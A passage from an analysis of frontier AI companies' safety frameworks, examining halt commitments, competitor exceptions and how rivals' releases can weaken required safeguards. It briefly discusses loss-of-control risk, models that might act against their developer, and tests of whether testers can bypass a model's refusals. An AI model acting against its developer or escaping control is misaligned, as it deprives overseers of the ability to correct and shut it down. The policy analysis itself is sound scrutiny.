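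The bottom row of the table assumes that the rival has no safeguards, but OpenAI's clause requires only that they not be comparable to its own. If the rival's safeguards stop half of the attackers and all 100 try the rival's model first, 50 succeed there and the other 50 turn to OpenAI's. If OpenAI's safeguards stop 95 per cent of attackers, 2 or 3 of those 50 succeed. If they stop only 60 per cent, 20 succeed. Relaxing the safeguards therefore adds 17 or 18 successes, even though every attacker was able to switch to the rival's model.

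All of this concerns people who misuse a model. OpenAI also requires some safeguards against a model that causes harm by itself. That risk doesn't depend on whether misusers could switch to a rival's model, so a rival's release would not offset the risk added by weakening these safeguards. An honest assessor would rarely judge that increase too small to be meaningful, at least for models capable of severe harm.

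### Counting rivals without an announcement

Section 4.3 applies when OpenAI changes the level of safeguards it requires. OpenAI also considers rivals' models under Section 4.2, which covers whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The Safety Advisory Group must weigh the model's capability, the associated risks, the safeguards and their effectiveness, and "the baseline risk from other deployments". To assess that baseline risk, the group reviews other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds and any public evidence of those models' safeguards.

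Suppose the group would normally reject safeguards that stop only 60 per cent of attackers. A rival then releases a model without safeguards that 80 of the 100 attackers can use. The group now calculates that the weaker safeguards would let through only seven more attackers than the stronger ones, and it finds them sufficient. Its verdict has changed without OpenAI formally lowering the requirement, which was always to "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

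On the most natural reading, OpenAI would not have to announce this. It promised to publicly acknowledge an adjustment under section 4.3, and here it has made none. It also would not have to keep its safeguards above the rival's, or to confirm rigorously what the rival had done, since public evidence is enough under section 4.2. The framework's change log fits this reading, since it lists attention to "other systems available on the market" separately from OpenAI's approach to a rival that releases a dangerous system.

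OpenAI did not write that section 4.3 applies whenever a rival's unguarded model makes the difference between approval and refusal. A lawyer might argue that it should, because it is the more specific rule, and that would be a better rule than the one OpenAI wrote. OpenAI also did not specify that a high baseline must count in favour of release, so a cautious group could conclude that a more dangerous world calls for stronger safeguards.

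OpenAI does have a weaker duty of disclosure. For major releases, it promises to publish the reasoning behind its decision and, if the model is beyond a High threshold, information about its safeguards. A candid account would mention a rival's model if it had changed the decision. However, OpenAI may redact or summarise what it publishes to protect its intellectual property or for safety, and it does not have to disclose that the same safeguards would have been insufficient a month earlier. Its employees can learn somewhat more, because they can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendations.

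Anthropic's test of safeguards also made it possible for the company to take account of a rival without using its formal exception. At both companies, the formal exception was harder to use than the alternative, and only the exception would certainly have required a public admission.

### Two companies with the same clause

Because OpenAI must stay more protective than the rival, two companies with this clause could not keep weakening their safeguards in response to each other, provided they agree on how to measure safeguards. Suppose company A's safeguards score 95 out of 100 and company B's score 80. A may relax its safeguards because B's are weaker, but only to 81. B may not relax at all, because A's are still stronger, so the decline stops after one step.

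No single score measures how protective a company's safeguards are. Safeguards include refusals, monitoring, identity checks and security, and companies can disagree about which matters most. Suppose company A is better at making its model refuse dangerous requests, company B is better at catching dangerous users, and each believes its own strength matters more. Both can sincerely claim to be more protective. If A cuts back its monitoring, which it considers secondary, B can trim its own monitoring and still stay ahead of A. If B has meanwhile let its refusals slip, A can trim its refusals and stay ahead of B. Both companies' safeguards get weaker, even though each company is ahead by its own measure at every step.

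The condition on overall risk ought to prevent this, but it might not if the companies apply it one cut at a time. If each cut lets one more attacker in a hundred succeed, each company can argue that its latest change does not meaningfully increase the risk, even though twenty such cuts would let twenty more in a hundred succeed. OpenAI did not fix a date from which to measure the increase, so every cut by a rival can become part of the baseline for the next assessment.

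One critic suggested a stricter version of the clause. OpenAI could relax its safeguards only if its model was no more capable than the rival's and its protections included all of the rival's and more. A trusted third party would judge whether it met these conditions. Under this version, neither A nor B could have relaxed its safeguards, because each was behind the other on one of them. Requiring companies to measure the increase in risk from a fixed date would address the small cuts.

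A third company could do more damage than either A or B. If company C has no safety framework and releases an unguarded model, A and B need only keep their safeguards stronger than C's, which hardly constrains them. The condition on overall risk is then the only real protection left. Anthropic's 2024 exception could have had a similar but milder effect. It set no floor, so Anthropic could have let its safeguards fall below a careless rival's if it judged the added risk to be small, and OpenAI could then have lowered its own to just above Anthropic's.

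### The critics and OpenAI's defence

Goldman and Kahn collected reactions the day after the update. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risks, told them that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, also thought the line about rivals signalled such a race, and concluded that competitive pressure rather than safety governs the company's decisions. Neither discussed the clause's conditions in the remarks Fortune printed. OpenAI says it promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's in order to avoid a race. That answer is reasonable as long as someone other than the competing developers compares the safeguards.

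Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", but his complaint was that OpenAI no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models given extra training for a particular purpose. He was happy overall to see the framework updated. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, worried more broadly that companies would stop prioritizing certain risks just as their systems came close to posing them.

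In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the 2023 framework but warned that it was very vague and relied on the company to honour its spirit. The 2025 exception requires more of the same trust, because OpenAI must fairly judge a competitor's safeguards, its own safeguards, and the threat from attackers whose number it cannot know, when it would gain commercially from deciding that the exception applies.

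*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the clause good, although its reviewer did not trust OpenAI to stay more protective than a rival and doubted that the framework was strong enough to constrain the company in any case. The reviewer argued that the exception might make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards were inadequate, because it could do so and still release its model. Without an exception, a company with poor safeguards is tempted to pretend that they are fine. Another commentator saw a benefit for the whole industry, since OpenAI would draw public attention to a reckless competitor by using the clause. Both benefits depend on OpenAI using section 4.3, but section 4.2 offers an easier way to reach the same release without admitting inadequate safeguards or accusing a competitor.

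The harshest assessment, published in September, was *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025). Its authors used affordance theory, which studies what an object makes possible for people, depending on whether they can find it and know how to use it. They applied the theory to the framework, asking what it requests, demands, encourages, discourages, refuses or allows for three actors: OpenAI's leadership, the Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee. In their scheme, only demands and refusals cannot be worked around.

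They found no demands in the framework and only one refusal, which protects the leadership because the Safety Advisory Group cannot block a decision by delaying its advice. They concluded that the framework allows the chief executive to release models with dangerous capabilities, "especially if other developers do so". They also saw section 4.3 as support for the hypothesis that developers will race to the bottom on safety without outside regulation.

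This result comes partly from the method. Coggins and colleagues stress that the framework is only a PDF file, and by that standard no voluntary policy could demand anything. They analysed no other company's framework, so they cannot show that OpenAI's is weaker than the rest. The clause shows that OpenAI wanted to keep the option of responding to a rival, but it does not by itself prove that the company will race.

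Their point about the chief executive is harder to dismiss. The framework's appendix on decisions makes OpenAI's leadership responsible for all final decisions, "including accepting any residual risks". The main text requires safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk, but if the advisory group finds that they do not, the chief executive can reject its advice and accept the remaining risk, whether or not a rival has done anything. The board could reverse the decision but is not obliged to. OpenAI could therefore meet every condition of section 4.3, deal with rivals under section 4.2, or have its chief executive accept the risk, and it could cite the framework to defend any of these choices.

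OpenAI has also published the *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its obligations under Californian and European law, and it contains no competitor exception. Under it, if a model's remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI does not release the model until further safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. OpenAI still uses the Preparedness Framework as well, so a release that passed under section 4.3 would also have to pass this test. But OpenAI decides what level of risk is acceptable, and the evidence it draws on includes "market analyses" and "insights from other deployed models".

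## Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI: halts that depend on judgment or on comparison with other models

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI each published a new edition of their framework between April and June 2026. Google DeepMind had earlier written that it might halt development of a model it could not make safe, and Meta had written that it would. Both have removed that wording, and all three companies now list conditions for going ahead. A company that fails to meet its conditions has to stop, so they can work as halt commitments, but each company judges for itself whether it has met them. At Google DeepMind, and to a lesser degree at Meta, that judgment can also depend on which models rivals have released.

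### Google DeepMind's missing pause clause

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published the first edition of its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024 and later editions on 4 February 2025, 22 September 2025 and 17 April 2026. The April 2026 edition, version 3.1, was still the newest on the company's list on 23 September, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026). In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) still used the same kinds of threshold.

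Google DeepMind's main thresholds are five critical capability levels, at which a model without safeguards could raise the risk of severe harm. Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and manipulation have one level each, and the automation of AI research has two. Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold just below each level so that staff can prepare before a model reaches that level. Version 3.1 adds two lower levels for harm that is significant but not severe.

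In the first edition of its safety framework, Google DeepMind (2024) said that if a model neared a critical level before its safeguards were ready, the company would either pause further deployment or development or take other steps, such as running more precise tests, to keep an unprotected model from reaching that level. In the second edition, Google DeepMind (2025) said only that its response might involve such a pause. METR still credited the September 2025 edition with conditions for halting both development and release.

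Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) no longer has a pause clause. When a model reaches an alert threshold, staff analyse it and draw up a response plan, which in most cases will centre on applying safeguards. The company no longer explains what it would do if the safeguards were not ready. The change log lists six changes in this version but does not mention the removal of the pause clause.

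Google DeepMind's condition for release is fairly firm. It will release a model that has reached a critical level only after "the appropriate governance function" has found the remaining risk acceptable. That body must have a safety case, a written argument that safeguards have reduced the risk enough. For small private releases, such as those to trusted testers, the company may skip the tests for critical capabilities if the same body would accept the risk even from a model at a critical level.

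Google DeepMind restricts training much less than release. It requires safeguards against misuse, such as refusals and monitoring, only for release to outsiders, and states that internal use and further development can go on without them. For models that can automate AI research, it also requires safeguards before high-risk internal use, such as letting the model build the company's security systems, but not before further training. Exempting training makes sense for misuse, because a terrorist cannot misuse a model that only Google's staff can reach, but less sense for models that might act against their developer. METR argued in 2023 that a developer can correct some faults of that kind only during training.

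Google DeepMind's only condition on training concerns security. It considers the risk of "further development or deployment" acceptable if its protection of the weights has reached a recommended level. This implies that a model with weaker protection should not be trained further, but Google DeepMind never says so. The company also accepts weaker protection if it judges that protection adequate, or judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. It must hold back a release whose risk it has not accepted, but it can avoid the implied pause in training by judging its security adequate.

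On 30 September 2026, with this edition in force, Google said it would withhold Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, from the public for now and give only restricted access, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The decision fits the framework, which treats a small release as less risky than a large one. Google can therefore show restraint under a framework that relies on judgment, but the framework gives outsiders little basis for predicting whether that restraint would last once a rival had released something comparable.

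### How rivals' models affect Google DeepMind's decisions

Google DeepMind measures the harm a model adds compared with a world without generative AI, so a rival's release cannot move a Google model below a misuse threshold. OpenAI similarly measures help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind considers rivals' models afterwards, when it decides whether its safeguards are good enough.

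Google DeepMind's decision to release a model depends partly on what other public models can do and how well their developers have protected them. If other models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, the company reasons, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". As at OpenAI, a rival's release can therefore lead the company to approve a model it would otherwise have refused, even though the model's own safeguards are unchanged. Google DeepMind does not have to announce that the rival's release changed its decision or rigorously confirm what the rival's model can do.

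Google DeepMind can also judge its security by comparison with other models. It accepts a security level below the recommended one if, for example, that level matches or exceeds the security of other models with similar capabilities or risks. It may also lower the recommendation itself when publicly available models with much the same abilities have weaker protection. OpenAI promised to keep its safeguards more protective than a rival's, whereas this rule only requires Google DeepMind to match other models' security. If two companies had this rule, each could cite the other's security to justify its own, and neither would ever have to reach the recommended level.

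When Google DeepMind assesses safeguards for models that can automate AI research, its list of factors includes the model's own tendencies and the severity of past incidents, but not what other companies have released. The omission is sensible because a rival's release does not offset the risk of losing control of a model. The comparison on security still applies to these models.

In February 2025 Google DeepMind warned that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. This potentially made the whole framework conditional on what competitors did. Version 3.1 omits the warning but keeps the premise that adopting certain safeguards would protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". That premise concerns how effective the safeguards would be and does not exempt the company from applying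 them.

The old condition survives more clearly in the security rules. The recommended levels follow a scale by RAND, an American research organisation. For weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, Google DeepMind recommends level 2+, which is meant to stop insiders and well-resourced attackers other than states. It recommends level 4 for a model that could do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at about the same cost. A thief with enough computing power could use such a model to quickly reach far more dangerous abilities, which the company writes could be catastrophic. But it emphasises that the frontier AI field "as a whole" must adopt level 4. If rivals declined, Google DeepMind could stay below level 4 for the kind of model whose theft it considers most dangerous, without breaking its promise.

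An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the new edition an improvement because it lowers thresholds and strengthens the security standard. It also says that the framework still relies on internal judgment and has limited external accountability, and that the new section on governance is thin. That section is one paragraph long and does not name the person or committee who makes the final decision.

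### Meta's 2025 tiers and the word "uniquely"

Meta published its first framework on 3 February 2025, and Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) dates version 1.1 to 14 July. Meta (2025) started from catastrophic outcomes, such as people with little skill obtaining chemical weapons, and described threat scenarios that could lead to each. It then sorted models into three tiers by how much they would help someone carry out a scenario. The second edition, from April 2026, keeps the three tiers but changes the criteria for each and what Meta must do when a model meets them.

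| Tier | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would uniquely enable a threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk: stop development | Further development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or release could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk: develop only with safeguards |
| High | The model gives significant help towards a scenario but does not enable one: do not release | Release could substantially contribute to a scenario: release only with safeguards |
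| Moderate | The model gives no significant help: release | The model could not substantially contribute to a scenario: release |

The 2025 edition contained one of the plainest halt rules of any framework. If a model reached the critical tier and Meta could not mitigate the risk, "we will stop development". One reader was pleasantly surprised by the strength of the commitment but wondered whether the high and critical tiers were distinct. The distinction decided whether training had to stop, and it depended on the word "uniquely". Meta explained in an appendix that a model is critical if the threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model".

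Suppose that in March Meta is training a model that would let small groups of unskilled people carry out the complicated laboratory work needed for a known chemical weapon. No other tool can do this, and Meta has no safeguard that works, so the model is critical and development stops. In April a rival releases an equally capable model with no safeguards. The scenario would now occur without Meta's model, so that model no longer uniquely enables it and is no longer critical. Meta can resume development by applying its definition again, without invoking an exception.

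The model might drop more than one tier. Meta reserved the high tier for models that give significant help but do not enable any scenario, and this model does enable one. Staff may measure a model's help with uplift studies, which compare people using the model with a control group working without it. Meta's control group has textbooks, the internet "and existing AI models". With access to the rival's model, the control group would do as well as the other group, so the study would find no significant help and the model would be in the moderate tier, marked "Release". The text therefore permits a model to go from "Stop development" to "Release" in a month although neither the model nor its safeguards have changed. A cautious assessor would surely reject this reading and treat the model as high risk.

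Meta's framework covered only "net new" outcomes, meaning ones that nobody could bring about with existing tools and resources, and Meta might drop an outcome that no longer met this test. A rival's model is an existing tool once it is on the market, so its release could also lead to such a removal.

Meta could also end or avoid a halt for reasons that did not involve rivals. When a model appeared to be critical, Meta would pause development and investigate whether another barrier would still prevent the catastrophe. If it found one, it would add that barrier to the framework as a new scenario and test the model again, and the model could then move down to high. This is defensible if the barrier is real, since an attacker who can make a weapon but cannot deliver it has not yet caused a catastrophe. But it also allowed Meta to end a halt by revising the framework that required it. A model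 was critical only if Meta could not mitigate the risk "in the proposed deployment context", so the company could also avoid that classification by planning a narrower release, although this would at least have made the release safer.

### What Meta kept and changed in 2026

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, version 2, took effect on 7 April 2026. According to its change log, Meta changed the measure for the critical tier from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and the measure for the high tier from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Meta announced the new edition the next day in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), calling it "significantly updated and more rigorous".

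Meta's 2026 rules are stricter than the 2025 edition in several respects, although the labels suggest a retreat. Under the 2025 edition, Meta could resume development once it had identified adequate safeguards. Now it must also have put them in place and validated that they reduce the risk to moderate. The trigger is also lower, since for most purposes a model now only has to be "a material factor" in a scenario, even if a rival's model would serve as well. The rules now also cover loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or shut down an AI system.

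The word "uniquely" remains in one branch of Meta's critical tier, which covers a model that is dangerous only after release and whose risk Meta cannot mitigate. While no equivalent model exists, Meta may develop it further only with validated safeguards. If a rival releases an equivalent, Meta's model no longer uniquely enables the scenario and drops to the high tier, where development is unrestricted. Meta must still reduce the risk to moderate before release, because the model still contributes substantially to the scenario. A rival's model can therefore lift a restriction on development, as in 2025, but the text no longer offers it as an easy route to releasing Meta's own. Meta has also removed the sentence that defined a critical model as one without which the scenario would not occur. A unique model is now "an essential controlling factor", which is vaguer and could be read as either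 still covering Meta's model or not once a rival's exists.

Meta has removed most of its other comparisons with rivals. An outcome is now "net new" if nobody could bring it about without general-purpose AI, so an outcome that a rival's model already makes possible can still qualify. In the main cyberattack scenarios, Meta compares an attack's cost and speed with what would be feasible without any frontier AI. But it did not update its definition of uplift studies, in which the control group still has existing AI models. If staff relied on such a study to decide whether a model contributes substantially to an outcome, a rival's release could still make Meta's model look harmless.

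Meta publishes more numbers than Google DeepMind or xAI. If a model solves at least 75 per cent of the challenges in any category of simple hacking tasks, given ten tries at each, Meta provisionally rates it high and will not deploy it until harder tests are complete. In an example for biological weapons, a model must refuse or answer safely at least 80 per cent of the time on a set of dangerous questions, and 40 per cent of the time when testers use known tricks to bypass its safeguards. Outsiders with the same tests and access to the model could check these results. The 40 per cent threshold is low, since a model could meet it while answering 60 per cent of the attacks unsafely, though Meta may raise it for more capable models.

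Some of the changes loosen the rules. In 2025 Meta limited access to a critical model to a small number of experts, and access to a model rated high to a core research team. It now promises "heightened access controls" without saying who would still have access. In 2025 it allowed benefits to be weighed against risks only for models below the critical tier, whereas its 2026 discussion of benefits applies to development and deployment decisions in general. One of Meta's tables allows development of a critical model to continue if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", which is looser than the reduction to moderate risk that Meta requires a page later.

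Muse Spark was the first model Meta reported on under the new edition. Meta found that it lacked the autonomy needed to pose a loss-of-control risk, so its release did not show how the company would act if a model reached the critical tier for that risk.

### xAI's wide condition with few details

xAI, which makes the Grok models, had only a draft framework when METR (2025) surveyed the field in March 2025. It issued a full edition on 20 August 2025, another on 31 December to comply with a new Californian law, and the current one on 30 June 2026. In August, xAI (2025) promised to outline "quantitative thresholds, metrics, and procedures" that it "may utilize" to manage risk, and it opened the December edition in similar terms. METR singled out xAI and the coding company Magic for their heavy reliance on numerical benchmarks.

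xAI's August edition had conditions only for halting release, but on paper the June 2026 rule covers much more. xAI (2026) will proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if it determines that the systemic risks are acceptable. The European Union's code of practice lists the same three activities, and xAI cites the code as the source of its terms. Neither Google DeepMind nor Meta has a single condition that covers training, internal use and release.

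The trigger is harder to check than before. xAI refers to risk tiers for each kind of danger but does not describe them, and the June edition gives no numerical limit that would make a risk unacceptable. The final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence", but xAI does not name anyone who makes it. The company says it carries out the evaluations before wider deployment, and it commits to a full assessment at least once a year. It applies the process during training "as appropriate", so a model might go through much of its development before anyone checked whether the condition for developing it was met.

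If the risk is too high, xAI must take measures to make it acceptable before going ahead. It may restrict some functions to trusted customers or government agencies, add controls for certain users, or assess the risk again. A second assessment could be a careful check, but the framework has no rule to stop xAI from using it to look for a more convenient answer.

xAI also has a rule for systems already running. If keeping a system on would "materially and unjustifiably" raise the likelihood of a risk, the company "may" shut it down temporarily until it has a more targeted response. The shutdown is optional. The word "unjustifiably" also implies that xAI could justify some material increases in risk, presumably by pointing to benefits. Nowhere else does the June edition provide for weighing benefits against risks.

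It also contains no competitor exception and no test that compares xAI's safeguards with those on other models. The closest provision is a list of background information that staff may collect, which includes market analysis and forecasts of general trends. The commitment is still not firm, because xAI can call any risk acceptable and so doesn't need a competitor exception to proceed.

### The newest editions compared

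Applied to the current texts, the six questions for judging a halt clause give these answers.

| Question | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stops? | Release, and high-risk internal use of models that automate AI research; training only if security is inadequate | Release in the high tier; development as well in the critical tier | Development, use and release |
| What triggers the stop? | A capability threshold and a finding that the remaining risk is unacceptable | A model's contribution to a threat scenario, judged partly by published test scores | A finding that the risk is unacceptable |
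| Who decides? | An unnamed "governance function" | The Chief AI Officer, supported by a Director of Alignment and Risk | Nobody named |
| Which exceptions exist? | Rivals' models can lower the safeguards and security needed; the benefits of open weights can excuse weaker security | No formal one, but a rival can end a model's "unique" status | None stated |
| What permits resumption? | The company's acceptance of the risk | Validated safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate | The company's acceptance of the risk |
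| How easily can the developer rewrite it? | Review at least once a year, with no notice period | Review at least once a year, with published reasons and no notice period | Periodic review, with no notice period |

Meta's text is the most specific about what would trigger a stop and what would end it, even though Meta deleted the word "stop". Its weakness is that the Chief AI Officer both supervises a model's risk assessment and approves its deployment. Meta's board oversees compliance but has no vote on individual models under the framework.

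### Whether thresholds should depend on other models

The best argument for considering rivals' models before halting is that a company that stops alone may prevent no harm if an equivalent model is already freely available. It still loses revenue that could have paid for safety research, and perhaps its influence over how the technology develops. Meta notes that a model good at finding software flaws helps defenders repair them as well as attackers exploit them, so withholding its model could also hurt defenders more than attackers if the attackers already have a rival's.

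Google DeepMind makes a similar argument about theft, saying that its recommended security levels would be "of limited social utility" unless the whole field applied them. The benefit of one company's security depends on the security of the others. Suppose that better security would cut the chance of a theft from Google from 10 per cent to 2 per cent, and let *q* be the chance that thieves obtain an equivalent model from another company within a year. If the thefts are independent, better security at Google lowers the chance that thieves obtain at least one such model by 8 × (1 − *q*) percentage points.

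If everyone else is careful and *q* is 2 per cent, Google's effort removes almost 8 percentage points of risk. If *q* is 50 per cent, it removes 4. It achieves nothing only when *q* is 100 per cent, for instance because a rival has published its weights. Real thieves prefer the easiest target, so the formula probably overstates the benefit of one company's effort in a careless industry. Even so, the argument is fully convincing only where an equivalent model is freely available, and Google DeepMind's comparison also covers rivals that merely protect their models less well.

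The main objection to a comparative rule is that the baseline rises with every release. Suppose assessors approve any model that adds no more than two successful attacks a year to those that existing models already make possible. If each release adds two, the first ten all pass, and the total reaches twenty. An absolute limit of five attacks a year would have stopped the third release, which brings the total to six. Under the comparative rule, nobody decides whether twenty attacks are tolerable, because assessors consider only the attacks each new model adds.

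A test of uniqueness fails with as few as two models. Suppose two companies release equally dangerous models in the same month. If only one company withheld its model, the threat scenario would still occur, because the other's would be available. Neither model uniquely enables the scenario, so neither was critical under Meta's 2025 definition, although the scenario would not have occurred if both companies had withheld their models. Philosophers call this overdetermination. The usual example is a victim who drinks lethal doses of poison from two people and would have died even if one of them had given none.

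Comparison with other models also gives the least careful developer the most influence, and companies that relax their safeguards because of that developer may have no obligation to tighten them again. If that developer later fixes its model, a release that Google DeepMind approved because of the model loses part of its justification. Google DeepMind writes that it "may" update its assessments after a release but does not commit to doing so when a rival improves. It also cannot take back weights it has already published.

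A fixed baseline can become outdated. Several years from now, a company that measures its models against a world without generative AI might have to put expensive safeguards on a model that can do no more than free software already does. A developer can address this by openly raising its threshold and explaining why, as it would for any other revision. The public could then see that the company had decided to accept more risk, and when. If the developer instead counts a rival's model as one factor among several in an internal assessment, it can make the same decision without leaving any public record.

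## Halt promises in the other published frameworks

Of the other seven companies in METR's survey, Microsoft, G42 and Magic promise to pause training under certain conditions. Amazon promises only to hold back releases, Nvidia mentions pausing but does not explain when it would, and Cohere has no halt rule. Naver had a rule against deploying high-risk systems but left it out of its new framework of July 2026.

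At Microsoft and Amazon, rivals' models can affect whether a model counts as dangerous, and so whether any halt rule applies to it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind can take rivals' models into account only at a later stage.

### Microsoft, G42 and Magic promise to pause training

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) has one of the broadest halt rules still in force. If Microsoft identifies a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate, it "will pause development and deployment" until mitigation methods catch up. The rule makes no exception for what rivals do. Microsoft repeats the promise in its report for the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

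Microsoft rates models low, medium, high or critical for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and autonomy. A model is high for weapons if, for example, it gives someone with a science degree meaningful help in making and delivering a known weapon. Safeguards must bring a high or critical model down to medium or low before release. Staff look for early signs of dangerous abilities during the main training run, after it and before deployment, so a pause could interrupt training. Microsoft also admits that security practices need more work before they can protect models at the critical level, so it would probably have to pause if one of its models reached that level now. In February 2026 it added loss of control and harmful manipulation to the dangers it tracks, but it has not yet set thresholds for either.

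Rivals' releases can affect how Microsoft rates a model. Its assessment considers how much the model adds to what people can do with the tools and information they already have, "including currently available open-weights models". Suppose Microsoft would rate a model high because it helps science graduates make a known chemical weapon, but another company then publishes the weights of an equally helpful model for anyone to download. Microsoft's model would now add nothing, so Microsoft could rate it medium and release it with ordinary safeguards, and the pause rule would not apply. OpenAI would still class such a model as High, because it compares models with the tools available in 2021.

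Comparing a model with available tools is easiest to justify when those tools are open-weights models, since attackers can remove their safeguards and nobody can recall them. But Microsoft's wording covers available tools in general, which could include a rival's chatbot with strong safeguards. The comparison is also only one factor in the rating, so a cautious assessor could give it little weight. Executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision on release. Microsoft may publish a revision up to 30 days after adopting it, so it could drop the pause rule before telling anyone outside the company.

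G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, published its framework in February 2025 to fulfil its Seoul pledge, as The National's *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches new AI safety framework amid global concern* (2025) reported. METR quotes the framework's two halt rules. Further development of a model's capabilities "must be paused" if G42 cannot reach the level of security the model needs, and deployment "must be restricted" if it cannot reach the necessary level of safeguards against misuse.

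G42's rule on training is firm, but its rule on deployment is less so, because "restricted" is a weaker term than "halted". Neither rule mentions rivals. G42's press release on PR Newswire lists limiting deployment as one of three possible responses when a model approaches a threshold, along with adding safeguards and modifying the system's behaviour. The thresholds cover only biological weapons and cyberattacks so far. G42's summary of its *Frontier AI Safety Framework* mentions autonomous operation and advanced manipulation as possible additions.

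Magic, a start-up that builds AI for writing software, had a policy by July 2024, when the AI research newsletter *Import AI 378* (Clark, 2024) covered its promise to test its systems for harms. Under Magic's unusual halt rule, if its models exceed certain benchmark scores before it has adequate tests for dangerous abilities, it "will halt further model development" until the tests are ready. Magic would have to stop because it did not know whether its model was dangerous, even if the model later turned out to be harmless. Outsiders could check whether the model had exceeded the scores if they could run the benchmarks on it, but Magic decides whether its tests are adequate.

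Magic's other rule applies once a risk passes a "red line". Magic's possible responses then include delaying or pausing development "in the worst case" until it has mitigated or contained the danger. This rule is looser because Magic decides which cases are the worst. Neither rule mentions rivals.

### Amazon holds back releases, and Naver no longer promises to

Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* makes a firm promise, but only about deployment. Amazon will not deploy a model that passes one of three critical thresholds until it has found and applied safeguards that appropriately mitigate the risk. The company tests models during training but does not promise to stop training a dangerous one or to keep its own staff from using it.

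That is reasonable for weapons and cyberattacks, where the danger comes mainly from outsiders. It makes much less sense for Amazon's third threshold, which a model reaches when it can replace human researchers and fully automate the research, development and deployment of dangerous frontier models. Amazon could use such a model for this work internally without selling it.

A model crosses Amazon's thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks only if it gives "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)". Amazon's example of such a tool is internet search, but a rival's chatbot is a publicly available tool too. If the chatbot helps attackers as much as Amazon's model does, then on a literal reading Amazon's model has not crossed the threshold, and Amazon may release it without the extra safeguards. Amazon could prevent this by measuring uplift against the tools of a fixed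 year, as OpenAI does for biological weapons. Amazon's senior leaders approve the safeguards and make the final decision on release. When a model crosses a threshold, the people who must receive a report include the senior vice-president over the team that built it.

Naver, the South Korean internet company, used to sort AI systems by whether they had a general or special purpose and by how much they needed safety guardrails, under its 2024 *AI Safety Framework (ASF)*. For special-purpose systems with a high need for guardrails, such as those used to make biochemical weapons, Naver's instruction was "Do not deploy AI systems". General-purpose systems with a high need could be deployed only after additional safety measures. Naver gave no test for telling a high need from a low one, and wrote that cases for the strictest rule might exist "in theory". It also promised to check for loss of control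 every three months, or sooner if performance grew sixfold, but did not commit to halting in response to the results.

Naver's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026), published on 7 July, drops the rule against deployment, the quarterly checks and loss of control as a category of risk. It applies to services, such as Naver's shopping agent, more than to models. Its strictest category covers services in high-risk fields that could greatly affect people's safety, economic interests or protection from discrimination. For these, Naver carries out an impact assessment before launch and continues testing afterwards. Naver also determines whether each service meets its safety standards, but does not say what happens to one that fails.

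Naver explains that its services now combine several models, some from other companies, so checking one model at a time is no longer enough. This is a good reason to add rules for services, but not to remove the halt rule for models. Naver's framework now has no rule that puts its Seoul promise into practice.

### Nvidia and Cohere

Nvidia's framework, *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025), applied from August 2025, when Nvidia had no frontier models under development. It defines a frontier model as one that exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced existing models, so the threshold rises whenever a rival releases a more capable model. A dangerous model that only matched the best existing one would not count as a frontier model. Nvidia could still put it in the highest risk category, which requires approval by an independent committee such as Nvidia's AI ethics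 committee.

Nvidia writes that its approach includes "mechanisms to pause development when necessary", but never specifies when a pause becomes necessary. It scores each hazard from 1 to 64 by multiplying ratings for likelihood, severity and how hard the hazard is to detect or predict, but no score triggers a halt. The scores would make a poor trigger because severity depends on how fast a harm begins and how long it lasts, not on how many people it hurts. Nvidia's sample analysis also gives disinformation a score of 49, which the formula cannot produce.

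METR found no halt condition in Cohere's framework. Cohere focuses on more ordinary harms, such as malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs, and its safeguards include blocklists, filters and human review.

| Company | What stops? | On what trigger? | Do rivals' models matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Development and release | A risk that Microsoft cannot sufficiently mitigate | Yes, when Microsoft rates how dangerous a model is |
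| G42 | Development; release may only be restricted | Security or other safeguards below the level the model needs | Not in the halt rules |
| Magic | Development | High benchmark scores before tests are ready, or a risk past a "red line" | Not in the halt rules |
| Amazon | Public release | A critical capability without adequate safeguards | Yes, on a literal reading of two of the three thresholds |
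| Naver | Nothing specified since July 2026 | None | There is no halt rule for them to affect |
| Nvidia | Development, "when necessary" | None specified | Yes, in the definition of a frontier model |
| Cohere | Nothing | None | There is no halt rule for them to affect |

### Seoul signatories without a framework, and China

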